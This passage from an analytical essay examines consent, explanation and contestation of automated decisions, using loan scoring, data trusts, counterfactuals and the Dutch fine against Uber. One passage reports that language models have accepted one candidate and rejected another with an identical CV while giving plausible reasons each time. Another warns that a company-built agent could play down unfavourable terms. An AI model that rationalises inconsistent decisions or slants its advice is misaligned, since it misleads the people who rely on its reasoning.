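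California's exceptions remove the opt-out in many of these cases, and its rules don't cover public authorities at all. An employer can use software to hire people, assign their work and set their pay without letting them refuse, provided the software serves its purpose and doesn't discriminate unlawfully. This leaves the people with the least bargaining power dependent on whether someone checks those conditions. One defense of the exceptions is that a refusal under such pressure would mean little.

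An applicant with only one lender to turn to can still choose freely between having software or an employee assess her application, if both are acceptable, just as a patient in a town with one hospital can choose between a local and a general anaesthetic. But the lender has little reason to keep the employee's assessment good, because it won't lose her business if the wait grows from three weeks to three months. Someone other than the applicant would have to limit the delay and check how often the employee gets it wrong.

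## Consent by trust, by delegate or for a limited purpose

A person who can't follow how a system decides may still be able to judge the people who run it, or know someone who can judge the system for her. Several writers therefore propose keeping consent but requiring the decision subject to understand less. Someone else would either take on duties to her in return for her permission or make the choice on her behalf.

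### Consent as an invitation to trust

Companies often can't say in advance what their software will do with people's data. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, conclude that consent given at the start is incomplete. In their view, a company that asks for consent also invites people to trust it with whatever it can't yet describe, much as someone who makes a promise invites the other person to rely on it. People have good reason to accept only if the company is ready to answer for what happens later, which means giving two kinds of explanation:

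- A remedial explanation is for someone the system has harmed or wronged.
- An updating explanation is for anyone whose data the company uses, if she asks, even when nothing has gone wrong.

In 2019 a man got a credit limit on Apple's new card that was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge think a company in this position owes the woman a remedial explanation, because without one she can't tell who should put things right, and because a proper apology includes an account of what happened.

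Updating explanations matter because trust should change with the evidence. People who click on pictures of traffic lights to prove they are human may be helping to train image recognition software for military drones. Someone who would object can't withdraw her trust until she learns of this use.

Before she ticks the box, the loan applicant would still need a general description of the system and would need to know that she can demand an explanation later. The idea suits a credit card, whose limit the software may change every month, better than a single loan, because she gains little by withdrawing her consent once the lender has refused the loan.

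### When the later explanation may be false

A model of 400 trees doesn't become easier to explain after it has made a decision. Kim and Routledge's worked example uses a much simpler model that multiplies each fact by a weight and adds the results, so a lender can list the facts with the largest products. They admit that deep learning is harder to explain and that researchers don't yet agree on what makes an explanation good.

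If the lender's explanations may be unfaithful, they tell the applicant little about whether it deserves her trust. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the lender judges people only on relevant grounds. It refuses her and sends a plausible explanation. If 95% of lenders that use only relevant grounds would send such a letter, and 90% of the others would too, her new estimate should be:

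0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 81%

The letter has hardly changed her estimate that the lender uses only relevant grounds. An outside tester could alter irrelevant facts in past applications and check whether the decisions change. If 95% of the lenders that use only relevant grounds pass this test but only 30% of the others do, a pass should raise her estimate from 80% to 93%, and a failure should lower it to 22%. She learns much more from the test than from the letter, although the test doesn't explain why she was refused.

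This counts against Kim and Routledge's premise that a company's readiness to explain is "unique" in assuring people that they can trust it. They weaken the premise by allowing that there may be other signs that a company can be trusted. They also suggest that companies could explain their systems to a trusted third party, such as a government body, and compare this to how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines.

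But much of what they propose doesn't depend on explaining the model. An updating explanation can cover what people at the company decided to do with the data, which is easy to report accurately. After refusing an applicant, the lender can also say who is responsible for the system and which change would have led to approval. It may be unable to say accurately why the model weighed her information as it did, and for that part of the decision she has to trust the lender or whoever tests the model.

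Kim and Routledge also ask whether people can reasonably trust companies that make their money by tracking and manipulating them. They accept that a right to explanation can't solve this problem, but think it would help customers see what they are dealing with.

### Permission with limited force

In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) doubts that better information will ever make most privacy consent meaningful. He has studied privacy for more than 25 years and says he still can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. But he doesn't want to abolish consent, because officials would then have to decide on nearly every use of personal data, and some people want to trade their data for discounts.

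He proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", somewhere between full consent and none. Murky consent would give an organisation only a weak licence to use data, subject to four duties:

- It must ask in a way that suits the risk. An opt-out may do when little is at stake, but greater risks call for an active yes, and high risks for warnings that slow people down.
- It must not use data in ways people wouldn't reasonably expect, even if its notice mentions them.
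- It must put people's interests before its own.
- It must not expose them or society to unreasonable risk.

Solove compares this to food safety. Shoppers may choose unhealthy food, but they can't consent to buying tainted food.

He limits his argument to the collection and use of data, but the duty to respect reasonable expectations would also help the loan applicant. If the software scored her on the spelling in her emails, her permission wouldn't cover this, even if a notice had mentioned it. The lender would therefore have to find out whether its model uses such facts. She would need to know only that software will decide, what is at stake and how to choose the employee, and she would rely on the lender's duties for everything else.

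Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, objects that it is unclear which risks count as high. She thinks organisations should have to obtain meaningful consent whatever the risk, and that judges in contract cases have already worked out useful tests. In a 2016 case against the credit agency TransUnion, for example, a US appeals court refused to presume that someone who clicks a box has notice of everything on the page and on the pages it links to. Hartzog and Solove (2026), in *Privacy as Contract?*, reply that contract law currently lacks the right tools, because it relies too heavily on the same idea of individual control that has failed in privacy law.

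In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, Richards and Hartzog argue that digital consent is most valid when people have to choose only rarely, can easily imagine the possible harm, and have reason to take the choice seriously. Mortgage applications largely meet these conditions, while cookie banners largely don't. PYMNTS's *Contextual Consent* (2026) supports the concern about frequency with a field experiment on a large online platform, where a consent decision had effects beyond the screen on which the user made it. But these conditions show only whether an applicant is likely to think carefully. A mortgage applicant can vividly imagine being refused and still have no accurate account of what would cause the refusal.

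In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) argue that the law should stop tolerating fictional consent and recognise consent only if the organisation has reliable evidence that the person actually understood the important terms. They note that companies already test comprehension in their online ethics training. But a lender can test applicants only on what it knows, which may not include how its model treats a new job. Where the grounds of a decision are material, as they are for mortgages, this standard would make consent to an inexplicable model invalid.

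If the law instead gives consent limited force, the result depends on enforcement. Solove wants organisations to remain unsure whether their licence will hold, because uncertainty would make them careful. He accepts that without rigorous enforcement they could comply on paper and change nothing. An applicant would then have consented in return for duties that nobody makes the lender carry out.

### Loyalty from a company with other interests

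Loyalty is the hardest of Solove's four duties to apply to a lender. The duty proposed in Richards and Hartzog's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) would require companies to act in the best interests of people who expose their data to them, and would forbid product designs that conflict with those interests. It is modelled on the duty that doctors and lawyers owe to patients and clients.

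Khan and Pozen, in *Symposium: A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that a duty of loyalty to users can work for companies like Facebook, because its directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit from advertising based on users' data. Khan and Pozen also argue that clients in traditional fiduciary relationships understand and approve the core terms, whereas surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users don't know it collects data to classify their interests. If this is right, a duty meant to protect people who don't understand a service still depends on some understanding. In the published article, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, they add that lawmakers who rely on loyalty may neglect stronger regulation.

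*The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) defends the duty of loyalty and proposes adding specific rules for five contexts, including data collection and attempts to influence people. These rules would make the duty less vague but wouldn't remove the conflict of interest.

A lender can't put every applicant's interests first when it decides whom to lend to, because some want loans they won't repay. But it could be loyal in how it presents the choice, for example by showing a young customer the high error rate for her age group as well as the lower one for long-standing customers.

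### Delegates who can test the system

The applicant could instead let someone who doesn't profit from her answer choose for her. Patients often leave such choices to a doctor, and employees may leave them to a union. A data trust, which manages people's data under a legal duty to act for them, could also choose for her. She would still need to know what she is handing over, roughly how the delegate will use its power, and how to take that power back.

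A union can help the employees who were afraid to refuse automated shift assignments. If it negotiates for everyone, the manager can't single out the three who objected. But members who preferred the software lose it too.

Collective delegates can also deal with choices that make sense for each person but not for the group. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, imagine a banking app that offers users a small discount for letting it track their activity in other apps. Each user may reasonably accept, but once enough of them have, the bank can make far more from the combined data than it gave up in discounts. A data trust could refuse on behalf of all its members or demand a larger share.

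A delegate may be no better than the applicant at summarising the model's 400 trees, but it doesn't need to if it can run the model. Suppose the lender gives a consumer group a copy. With the applicant's permission, the group runs her application through it and tells her whether to choose the software or the employee. The lender doesn't see the result, so it hasn't yet assessed her. The advice takes account of all 30 facts about her, although nobody has explained the model to her.

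The lender would probably object that the group could try out false answers until it found a version that passed. The lender could prevent this by allowing one run per person and comparing the group's entries with her actual form.

If everyone uses the service, the software's decisions would still influence the employee's. On the earlier figures, the software would refuse 2,000 of 12,000 applicants, and 1,200 of those 2,000 would not repay. If the group sends all 2,000 to the employee, 60% of the files she sees will belong to people who would not repay, and she can infer that the software would have refused every applicant she sees. The lender could hide the requests among copies of other files, as it could with opt-outs, but it would need many more copies.

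### Browser signals and software agents

The simplest delegate is a browser setting such as Global Privacy Control, which tells every website a person visits that she doesn't want it to sell or share her data. Earlier attempts, such as Do Not Track, achieved little, and Solove cites the finding that neither the US nor the EU made websites obey that signal. California's privacy regulations give Global Privacy Control legal support, though in 2024 Solove thought it was too early to say whether it would succeed.

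He argues that software can easily refuse everything for someone but can't easily weigh risks and benefits that differ from case to case. A signal meaning "I want a human to decide" would therefore work for a person who always wants that, but it would serve the loan applicant badly if she was better off having the software decide on a loan for a washing machine and the employee decide on a mortgage.

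Pasquale and Carter expect language models to make finer distinctions. A user would explain her preferences in a short conversation, and the agent would read each company's terms and turn down those she would dislike. In a 2019 test they cite, an older kind of program found 80% of the potentially unfair clauses in online terms of service. At that rate, the program would miss an average of one such clause in a contract that had five.

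Even an agent that missed nothing would know only what the company had written. If it read the lender's leaflet about "main factors", it would repeat the leaflet's false account of the model. To do better, it would need the kind of access that the consumer group has.

A software agent's mistake could also be hard to undo. Pasquale and Carter explain that American law on electronic transactions lets software agents form contracts even if no person has reviewed the terms. A user whose agent wrongly accepts terms may be bound by them and have to seek compensation from the developer.

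Their main worry is that companies that want people's data will build and promote their own agents. Such an agent could play down unfavourable terms, or collect more data on the pretext of needing it to give advice. Governments could license agents or impose a duty of loyalty on them. The European Law Institute, an organisation of legal experts, has proposed that agents disclose conflicts of interest before people agree to use them. Pasquale and Carter note that many people won't read or understand that disclosure either.

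### Consent for a range of uses or a limited time

Medical researchers often want to keep tissue for studies that no one has planned yet. Under broad consent, a donor permits a range of future research without hearing about each study, usually on condition that an ethics committee approves it. Under renewable consent, researchers come back to the donor over time so that she can reconsider. In a similar example, Kim and Routledge say that a patient who agreed to surgery should be able to veto later research on the removed tissue.

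A lender could combine the two. The applicant might allow software to decide on any credit up to €2,000 for two years, using only the 30 facts on a published list. She would have to know those limits, the stakes, who checks that the lender respects the limits, and how to end the arrangement. She would know no more about the model, but a mistake could do her less harm.

The objection to broad permission is that people don't think about the individual cases it will cover. American law used to require consent each time a company disclosed which video someone had watched. After lobbying by Netflix, Congress allowed a single consent to cover everything a person watches for two years. Solove cites the legal scholar William McGeveran, who argues that people would stop to consider each video if asked about it, but a blanket consent may cover videos they would rather keep private.

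Asking for consent more often brings back the problem of too many requests. The lender could ask again only when it changes the model substantially, but a change that affects few applicants overall may affect a much larger share of one group. Suppose the lender reruns 10,000 past applications through a new version, and 150 decisions (1.5%) change. If 90 of those decisions concern the 1,000 applicants who had recently changed jobs, the rate for that group is 9%, and the lender should ask them again even if it asks no one else.

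Renewal also protects people only if they know they can withdraw. Jawa and colleagues (2023) cite a meta-analysis of surgical research in which only 54% of participants understood the aims of their study and fewer than half understood that they could withdraw. Permission that expires after two years unless renewed is safer than permission that lasts until the person objects, because it doesn't depend on her remembering that she gave it. Neither expiry nor objection can undo decisions the lender has already made.

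### How a lay person could tell whom to trust

The value of broad or delegated consent depends on the quality of the committee that reviews the studies or the delegate who decides. The applicant no longer has to understand the model, but she must judge someone who claims to have checked it. This is easier because a single consumer group can test forty lenders, and she has to assess only the group. It is also riskier, because a mistake about the group would affect her dealings with all forty.

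She can find out some useful things without technical knowledge, such as who pays the group, whether it has access to the models or only to the lenders' leaflets, and whether anyone repeats its tests. Her own experience will help less, because few people apply for more than a handful of mortgages, and someone the software refuses rarely learns what the employee would have decided.

The group's past advice is better evidence. If it has told some members to choose the software and others to choose the employee, and has published results that embarrassed lenders, it has done things a group working for the lenders would be unlikely to do. If it recommends the software to everyone and earns a commission on each loan, she learns almost nothing from its recommendation.

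## Contesting decisions and limiting them without consent

Suppose the woman who has just changed jobs finds nobody she trusts to choose for her, ticks the box without understanding the model, and the lender refuses her. She can still challenge the decision, and the law can still restrict how the lender makes it, regardless of what she understood when she ticked the box.

### Two ways a refusal can be wrong

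The lender tells her that three more months in her job would have been enough. If she accepts the refusal as correct, she can wait three months and apply again, which is recourse. If she thinks the lender made a mistake, she can contest the refusal and ask for the loan now. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that researchers have neglected contestation partly because nobody had defined it precisely. They define two kinds of wrong decision, both judged by the organisation's own aims:

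- A decision is normatively incorrect if it misjudges the thing the organisation cares about. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so it makes a normatively incorrect decision when it refuses someone who would have repaid.
- A decision is epistemically incorrect if it departs from what the person's facts support. The lender accepts a risk of just under 30%, so it makes an epistemically incorrect decision when it refuses someone whose facts give her more than a 70% chance of repaying.

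In symbols, the epistemically correct rule and the lender's actual rule are:

correct: approve if p(x) > 0.7

actual: approve if p̂(x̃) > 0.7

Here x stands for the true facts about the applicant, and p(x) for the true chance that someone with those facts repays. The lender knows neither for certain, but it has the facts in its file, x̃, and the model's estimate, p̂. Its decision can therefore be wrong because the model estimates badly or the file contains mistakes.

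If a lender refuses 100 people whose facts give each of them a true 62% chance of repaying, every refusal is epistemically correct, but about 62 of them would have repaid. An applicant who says "I would have repaid" may well be right but have no evidence to show the lender.

### Explanations that reveal an error somewhere nearby

An explanation that conflicts with common sense doesn't necessarily give an applicant evidence that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German credit data, and it refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 marks. The smallest change that would have reversed the decision (the closest counterfactual) was to ask for 38 marks more. LIME likewise gave the size of the loan a positive weight. Borrowing more doesn't usually make people more likely to repay, so something has gone wrong, but the refusal may still have been right.

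They prove the general point with a deliberately simple case. Each applicant has a number from 0 to 100, equal to her percentage chance of repaying. A lender with a 50% threshold should approve everyone at 50 or above, but its faulty model approves people between 25 and 75 instead. The model refuses an applicant at 20, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved her at 26. She objects that people at 20 and 26 are nearly the same and should get the same answer. She is right, but both should be refused, because the model's mistake is approving people at 26.

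LIME and anchors have the same weakness, in that both can reveal a fault in a model even when the decision they explain is correct. Near 60, this model's score falls as the applicant's number rises, and LIME correctly shows this. The scores are wrong, but the model still correctly approves everyone near 60. An anchor might be the rule that the model approves everyone between 25 and 75, which conflicts with the sound rule that people below 50 should not get loans. That conflict exposes a mistake about someone at 49, but the same anchor also covers someone at 55, whom the model correctly approves.

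In each case, the applicant's intuition is correct and the explanation is faithful, but together they establish only that the model makes an error about someone similar, as most models do. The odd advice about the 38 marks may have more to do with the lender's choice of model. That model, a decision tree that Freiesleben and colleagues let grow without limit, was right about 68% of applicants in the test data, while a tree with at most three questions per applicant was right about 73%.

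### Evidence that supports a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision: disagreement between equally good models, wrong data, and facts the model didn't use.

The lender could have trained many models as good as the one it uses. Suppose it trains 100 by the same procedure, varying only choices such as the random numbers used in training, and 65 refuse the woman with the new job while 35 approve her. Only one answer fits her facts, so at least 35 of the models are wrong about her. If her file is accurate, a model drawn at random from this procedure therefore has at least a 35% chance of getting her case wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this smaller share, and to build the comparison models without looking at the applicant's file so that they can't select models that agree.

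The figure doesn't show which answer is wrong. If the lender should refuse her, the mistaken models are the 35 that approve. All 100 could also agree and be wrong, for instance because they learned from the same data, which included too few people in new jobs. A split of 65 to 35 seems a good reason for an employee to read her file, but a weak reason to reverse the refusal without further evidence. If 65 had approved her instead, the lender could hardly defend a refusal that depended on which model it happened to train.

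Decisions based on wrong data are a simpler case. Suppose the applicant's file includes a court judgment against another woman with the same name, and her score rises from 62% to 74% when the lender deletes it. The lender should then approve her, because refusing would mean doubting the model it relies on. She has to see her file to discover the mistake, and someone has to run the model on the corrected file to find out whether the mistake mattered. Freiesleben and colleagues would let applicants try a limited number of alternative inputs themselves.

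The third kind of evidence helps the woman who missed three payments while she was in hospital. Her file is accurate and the model may have estimated her chances correctly from it, but her doctor's letter attributes the missed payments to her hospital stay. Under the philosophical principle of total evidence, people should base their beliefs on everything they know. Freiesleben and colleagues support this principle by proving that, with ideal models, using more facts never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions.

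That proof works for a threshold of 50% but not for the lender's 70%. Suppose 72 of 100 similar applicants would repay. The lender approves them all and makes 28 mistakes. A new fact then splits them into two groups of 50, with 30 who would repay in the first and 42 in the second. The lender now refuses the first group and makes 30 wrong refusals and eight bad loans, or 38 mistakes in total. By its own standard it has still done better, because a 70% threshold implies that a bad loan is more than twice as bad as a wrong refusal. The lender therefore has reason to consider the letter, but new facts can also count against applicants.

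It has no model that includes stays in hospital, so it can't calculate how much the letter should change her score. She has to argue for the size of the change herself, and an employee has to judge her argument. The case is easier if her score was close to 70% or if the model is not very accurate.

An applicant can use all this evidence to show that the lender didn't meet its own standards. If she thinks that the 70% threshold is too strict, or that the lender shouldn't count her age, she needs a moral or legal argument instead.

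### What counterfactuals can contribute

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) set a lower standard for evidence. They count a decision as contestable if the person has information she can use as grounds for demanding that it be revoked, and they separate what is enough to trigger a review from what is enough to overturn the decision. The advice about the 38 marks could be enough to trigger a review, so the two papers conflict less than they first seem to.

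Counterfactuals are most powerful when the complaint is about discrimination. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's software rejects Kenji. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. Huang and Grote think he may rely on the counterfactual about race, even if the extra year is the smaller change. Freiesleben and colleagues' theorems don't weaken his case, because they concern whether a decision is accurate, and he objects to his race having made any difference.

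An employer that chose which counterfactual to send would probably tell Kenji about the extra year. Testing each protected characteristic separately is also not enough, because a model might reject a woman of colour whom it would accept only if she were both white and a man. Ten yes-or-no characteristics would require testing 1,023 combinations of changes.

Contesting other mistakes requires knowledge that the explanation doesn't supply. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns from a counterfactual explanation that his diet made the difference. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the prediction looks reasonable, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He would need to know all this to use the counterfactual to argue that the usual pattern doesn't apply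 to him. For a clerical error, such as a wrong debt figure in a mortgage application, Huang and Grote recommend simply asking the applicant to check her record.

Huang and Grote propose that people choose which counterfactuals to test, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The woman with the new job might try an earlier start date, then remove the court judgment, then change both. The organisation would have to limit the number of tries, because someone with enough of them could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. This process costs far more than sending an automatic letter. Huang and Grote also accept that people who learn how a model works can manipulate their applications, and that privileged people are better placed to do so.

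### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

The lender might show that its refusal was reasonable without describing how the model reached it. Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They imagine John, who gives blood to find out whether he has a disease because that is easier than going to his doctor. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting patients at risk.

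They compare a justification to the reasons a trial judge gives. An American appeals court asks whether those reasons are sound, and generally doesn't investigate what went on in the judge's mind. In their view, organisations should defend automated decisions in the same way, and the people affected have a stronger claim to a justification than to an explanation.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies a similar idea to credit. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, where someone reaches a conclusion, and the context of justification, where they defend it. A Polish court that follows an expert's opinion can't just write that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank, similarly, shouldn't just cite a score, but should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connect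 them in an argument that the applicant and a supervisor can follow.

A lender might write: "After rent and debts you have €200 a month left. The loan would cost you €350 a month, and we don't lend to people who can't cover the payments from their income." The applicant can check those figures and dispute the rule. The letter contains nothing about the model's 400 trees, so their complexity doesn't make it harder to write.

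But the lender could send the same letter even if the model had refused her because of her religion. If a justification needn't mention what produced the decision, an organisation can decide on bad grounds and look for good ones afterwards. Babic and colleagues recognise that justifications could become an "opiate for the masses", and say that pacifying people would not be a good reason to require them. They offer three better ones: justifications expose an organisation's stated reasons to criticism, give society an occasion to reconsider a policy, and show respect for the person who has lost out.

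Their flu example illustrates the first two. A hospital says that it treats the sickest patients first, but it turns out to refuse Black patients four times as often as white ones. Critics can use the stated reason to work out what to investigate. If the white patients are sicker, the policy may be justified, but if the hospital's tests miss illness in Black patients, its reason doesn't support what it did.

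This answers the objection only if someone checks the stated reason against other decisions. If the lender approved 300 of 500 applicants whose budgets were as tight as hers, it isn't applying the rule stated in its letter. If her file includes her religion, the lender or an auditor can also change it and run the model again, whereas an appeals court can't do this with a trial judge. Babic and colleagues themselves accept that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal, so the actual cause of a decision is sometimes relevant. For the loan, a justification seems acceptable if it comes with tests of whether the decision rested on unacceptable grounds, and much less acceptable without them.

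Górski thinks language models could in principle draft justifications, with a layer of expert rules to catch errors. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automating justifications, because someone has to choose between competing values. Rationalisation is also a greater worry with language models, which have accepted one candidate and rejected another with the same CV, giving plausible reasons each time. A lender could ask its model for one letter that justifies refusing the applicant and another that justifies approving her. If both are convincing, neither is much of a check on the decision.

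### Limits that apply whatever people agreed to

Contestation and justification both come after the decision. Some rules restrict the lender beforehand, and an applicant can't waive them by ticking a box.

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. Górski discusses its ban on social scoring, which covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personality, if the score leads to them being treated badly in an unrelated context or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. Ordinary credit scoring remains legal, but the Consumer Credit Directive lets lenders use only information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances that is necessary and proportionate for the loan. Researchers have tried scoring borrowers by their social networks, but a lender would find it hard to defend this under the directive, even if the applicant had agreed.

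Huang and Grote note that when a model is tested before use, developers and organisations have to show that it is reliable, whereas a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself. An auditor can also examine what a model predicts. For example, a system that uses the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they are will underestimate the needs of people who couldn't get care, a flaw that no patient could discover from her own result.

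The law can also require human involvement in a decision. The GDPR's right to human intervention applies even to people who have consented to automated decisions. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work goes further by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close the account of someone who works through an app.

Finally, the law can make organisations pay for their mistakes. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 300 people each year because of errors in its files, and asking all 12,000 applicants to check their files would cost €5 per applicant, or €60,000. If the lender owes each wrongly refused person €400, it pays €120,000 in total, so the checks save money. But if only a quarter of those people claim, it pays €30,000, so skipping the checks saves money.

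### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software suspend and remove drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

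PPC Land reports that from 2018 to 2022, Uber's software monitored how people drove and how customers rated them. It suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. According to the authority, it also suspended drivers with low ratings and removed some of them permanently. Drivers earned nothing from Uber while their accounts were closed.

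The authority found that no human took part in these decisions and that Uber had told drivers too little about them. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* cites Article 22, on automated decisions, and Article 13, on information for the people concerned, as the legal grounds. According to PPC Land, the authority did not divide the fine between the two findings and says Uber has since stopped the practice.

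Uber rejects the decision. As Reuters journalist Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent removals. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud.

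The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that, and the legal maximum is 4%. The only larger GDPR fine was Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023. Uber has appealed and is still fighting Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024. It may pay much less, since an analysis cited by PPC Land found that companies had overturned or were challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026.

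The authority had to establish whether a person had looked at the case and what Uber had told drivers. A regulator can investigate both without a faithful explanation of the model, so the authority didn't have to work out how the software distinguished a dishonest detour from a route around a traffic jam. A rule requiring human review is easier to enforce than a duty to explain, but it protects drivers only if the reviewer does more than confirm the software's answer.

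### The burden on the person harmed

The drivers waited about six years from their complaint to this decision, and the fine doesn't compensate them. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

Someone who contests a decision alone has to learn that software made it, suspect a mistake, find evidence and spend time on the dispute. PPC Land mentions a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five people didn't know about their right to human intervention. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 800 people, one in five of them contests the decision, and half of those succeed. Their challenges correct 80 of the 800 mistakes, probably for the people with the most time and confidence.

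The lender can take over much of this work. It can show every applicant her file before the model runs, and have an employee review every refusal on which its equally good models disagree. When one applicant proves that a court register contains a mix-up between two people with the same name, the lender can check every file that draws on that register. It can't find the doctor's letter for her, so when it refuses her, it also has to ask whether her file leaves anything out.

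Freiesleben and colleagues admit that their framework works best when both sides want the correct decision. A lender gains from approving people who will repay, so it has some reason to listen. An employer with 500 applicants for one job has much less reason to, because another good candidate is always available. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence and mediate when interests conflict. They suggest that an organisation that can't support contestation perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

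### The charge of paternalism

Limits that nobody can waive also restrict people who would like to waive them. A young man with no credit history might want a lender to look at his social network because his friends all repay their loans and he has no other way to show that he is reliable. If the law forbids this, a rule meant to protect him may prevent him from getting a loan. If he understands and accepts the risk, the rule also seems to treat him as unable to run his own life.

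One reason for a ban is that a borrower's choice to share his contacts affects other people. A lender that scores people by their friends will mark down someone whose friends don't repay, and if most reliable borrowers share their contacts, it may grow suspicious of anyone who refuses. A ban protects those people even if the borrower who agreed to share would have been better off without it.

When a limit is meant to protect the applicant herself, its justification depends on how well she understood what she was accepting. Philosophers distinguish hard paternalism, which overrides a person's informed choice for her own good, from soft paternalism, which interferes only when the choice isn't properly informed or voluntary. If she can't find out what grounds a model will use to judge her, a rule against irrelevant grounds doesn't override an informed choice, and she would presumably want the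 rule anyway. This defence doesn't justify overriding the choice of someone who knows the error rates, the delay and the alternative, and prefers a quick answer from software.

The limits also differ in how much choice they remove. Audits and liability leave a borrower free to choose the software, although she may pay for them through higher interest. A rule that an employee must decide every application removes that choice, and on the earlier figures it would lead the lender to wrongly refuse 500 more of every 10,000 people who would repay. A right to human review after a refusal would avoid most of those extra errors. Review after the decision works less well for Uber's drivers, because a driver loses income as soon as the software closes his account. Uber could instead have a person review each case before closing the account, looking at urgent cases within minutes to protect passengers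 and letting a driver with low ratings keep working until someone has read his file.
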